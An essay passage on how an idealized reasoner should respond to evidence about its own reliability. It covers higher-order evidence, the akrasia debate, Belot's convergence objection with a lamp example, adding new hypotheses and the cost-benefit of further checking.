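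The engineer's warning differs from ordinary evidence because it is only about R's reasoning, not the number. Christensen (2010) points out in *Higher-Order Evidence* that a new weather forecast can require people to change their credence in sunshine without suggesting that they reasoned badly before.

The case for doubt is that R cannot tell whether it is flawless. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, suggests that even a perfect agent might be uncertain of its own perfection. A faulty R would be just as confident in its proofs, and by Löb's theorem R cannot settle the matter by proving that whatever it proves is true. But lowering its credence in a truth of arithmetic to 0.75, for example, would break the laws of probability. R must therefore either break those laws or disregard good evidence about itself. On Christensen's view, it should lower its credence.

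Titelbaum argues the opposite in *In Defense of Right Reason* (2012). He starts from the premise that it is irrational to be akratic, that is, to hold a belief that one thinks rationality forbids. Suppose that rationality requires R to believe that the number is prime, but R has come to think that rationality forbids this. R is then irrational either way, because keeping the belief is akratic and dropping it violates what rationality requires. Titelbaum concludes that a false belief about what rationality requires is always a rational mistake, even if a convincing warning led to it. A reasoner that evaluated the evidence correctly should therefore keep its conclusion even if an equally capable reasoner disagrees.

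One can also reject one of Titelbaum's premises. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) shows that his conclusion results from a conflict between three plausible claims: that people can make reasonable mistakes about any subject, including rationality; that akrasia is irrational; and that the requirements of rationality apply to everyone. Titelbaum gives up the first, which the paper argues against. Christensen, in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, gives reasons to doubt principles that forbid akratic belief.

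The ban on akrasia seems too strict for credences. If Hume's merchant is sure that the right credence in his total is either 0.85 or 0.95, he is also sure that it is not 0.9. Yet 0.9 is a sensible credence for him to have.

Titelbaum's conclusion is also hard to use as advice. R would do best to trust its proofs if they are correct, but a faulty reasoner following this advice would trust its mistakes. Suppose the engineer gives the same warning to 100 reasoners, and 75 of them have reached the right answer. If they all keep a credence of 1 in their answers, their average squared error is 0.25. If they all lower it to 0.75, the average is about 0.19. The reasoners with correct proofs do worse by doubting them, but they can't tell that their proofs are correct.

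This conflict comes partly from combining two ideals. Wolfgang Schwarz notes on his blog that in the usual models, an ideally rational agent has no use for reasoning, because it already knows everything that follows from what it knows. R needs proofs, so it is not such an agent, even if it never makes a mistake. A standard that requires certainty in every theorem is little help to R in deciding how to respond to a warning.

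How far a warning should lower a credence depends on how reliable the reasoner is in similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an eyewitness who is sure she recognised someone, then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. If she learns that equally confident witnesses are right 70% of the time, a credence of about 0.7 is reasonable unless she has evidence that her case is different. R can also test itself on numbers whose primality it already knows, or send its proof to an outside checker.

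### Certain of reaching the truth

The philosopher Gordon Belot objects that Bayesian reasoners are overconfident about their own method because they are certain that they will converge on the truth. This certainty follows from a theorem of probability theory that applies to any precisely defined hypothesis about an endless series of observations. Under the usual assumptions, a reasoner that conditions on each observation must be certain in advance that its credence in the hypothesis will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

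For example, suppose R observes a lamp once a day and considers two hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.5. A working lamp is on or off each day with equal probability, forever. A defective lamp behaves the same way until it fails for good, which has an even chance of happening each day. R is certain that it will find out which kind of lamp it has. A defective lamp will eventually stay dark, which will raise R's credence in a defect towards 1, whereas a working lamp should keep coming on, which will lower that credence towards 0.

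Now suppose the lamp comes on only on days 1, 8, 22, 50, 106 and so on, with each dark period about twice as long as the last. By day 7, R's credence that the lamp is defective is above 0.95. When the lamp comes on the next day, it falls to about 0.004. By day 21 R's credence is above 0.95 again, and on day 22 it falls to less than one in a million. These swings never stop, so R never settles on an answer, even though the lamp never fails.

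R gave a credence of 0 to every series that would keep its credence swinging in this way. Yet any finite record of the lamp could be the start of such a series, so no finite set of observations can rule them all out. R was open-minded about the lamp, but no observation could change its certainty that it would succeed, because that certainty was a credence of 1.

One reply is to drop the usual assumption of countable additivity, under which a reasoner's credence that one of infinitely many incompatible statements is true equals the sum of its credences in each. Bruno de Finetti argued against this assumption with a fair lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. A reasoner must have credence 0 that any given ticket will win, since equal positive credences would add up to more than 1, but one ticket is certain to win. Without countable additivity, R can have a credence below 1 that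 it will converge. R also loses the theorem's guarantee, but that guarantee was only as reliable as R's starting assumptions.

In practice, R's certainty about the endless future does less harm than its having considered too few hypotheses. Someone who saw R make the same mistake several times would suspect that the lamp follows a schedule. Conditioning cannot lead R to this idea, because R has no credence in a hypothesis it has never considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule for such cases, which Shimony and Wesley Salmon sketched and Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed in 2016. When a reasoner thinks of a new hypothesis, it should keep the ratios between its credences in the old ones. If two old hypotheses have odds of 1 to 2 and the new one gets a weight of 3, the odds become 1 to 2 to 3, and the credence in the first falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The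 rule does not determine what weight the new hypothesis should get.

### When to stop checking

A reasoner that tried to reconsider everything would never finish. The 1985 theory does not address this problem because it assumes unlimited mental capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that changing an infinite set of beliefs can take infinite resources. Harman proposed principles for reasoners with limited resources in 1986, and later models let such reasoners work with a short list of beliefs instead of everything those beliefs imply.

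Whether another check is worthwhile depends on its cost, how many errors it would catch and how much an error would matter. Suppose a company is 99% confident that a calculation is correct, and would lose $10,000 by relying on it if it were wrong. A check costs $50, catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm. The first check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $90, which is more than it costs. If the calculation passes, the probability of an error falls to about 0.001. A second independent check would then save only about $9, so the company should stop checking and act. If an error would cost a million dollars, the company should pay for three checks before acting.

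There is therefore no single credence at which a belief becomes firm enough to act on. Leonard Savage and John Harsanyi argued that people often simplify a decision by assuming something, because the problem would otherwise be unmanageable. For example, the company might assume that its bank will not fail this week. John Earman worries about credences that rest on such assumptions, because a decision should also depend on how probable the assumption is. This is a good reason to estimate roughly how likely the assumption is to be false and how much the company would lose if it were. If the expected loss is small compared with the cost of investigating, the company can rely on the assumption for this decision without being certain of it.

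A reasoner can act on a belief while staying open to later evidence, and it can sensibly wait to reinvestigate until there is enough evidence to matter. Suppose its credence is 0.999 and a piece of evidence is 10 times more probable if the belief is false. This lowers the credence only to 0.99, which may not justify another investigation. But three such pieces, if independent, lower it to about 0.5. A reasoner that dismissed and forgot each one would miss their combined effect, so it should keep a record of the evidence it has set aside.
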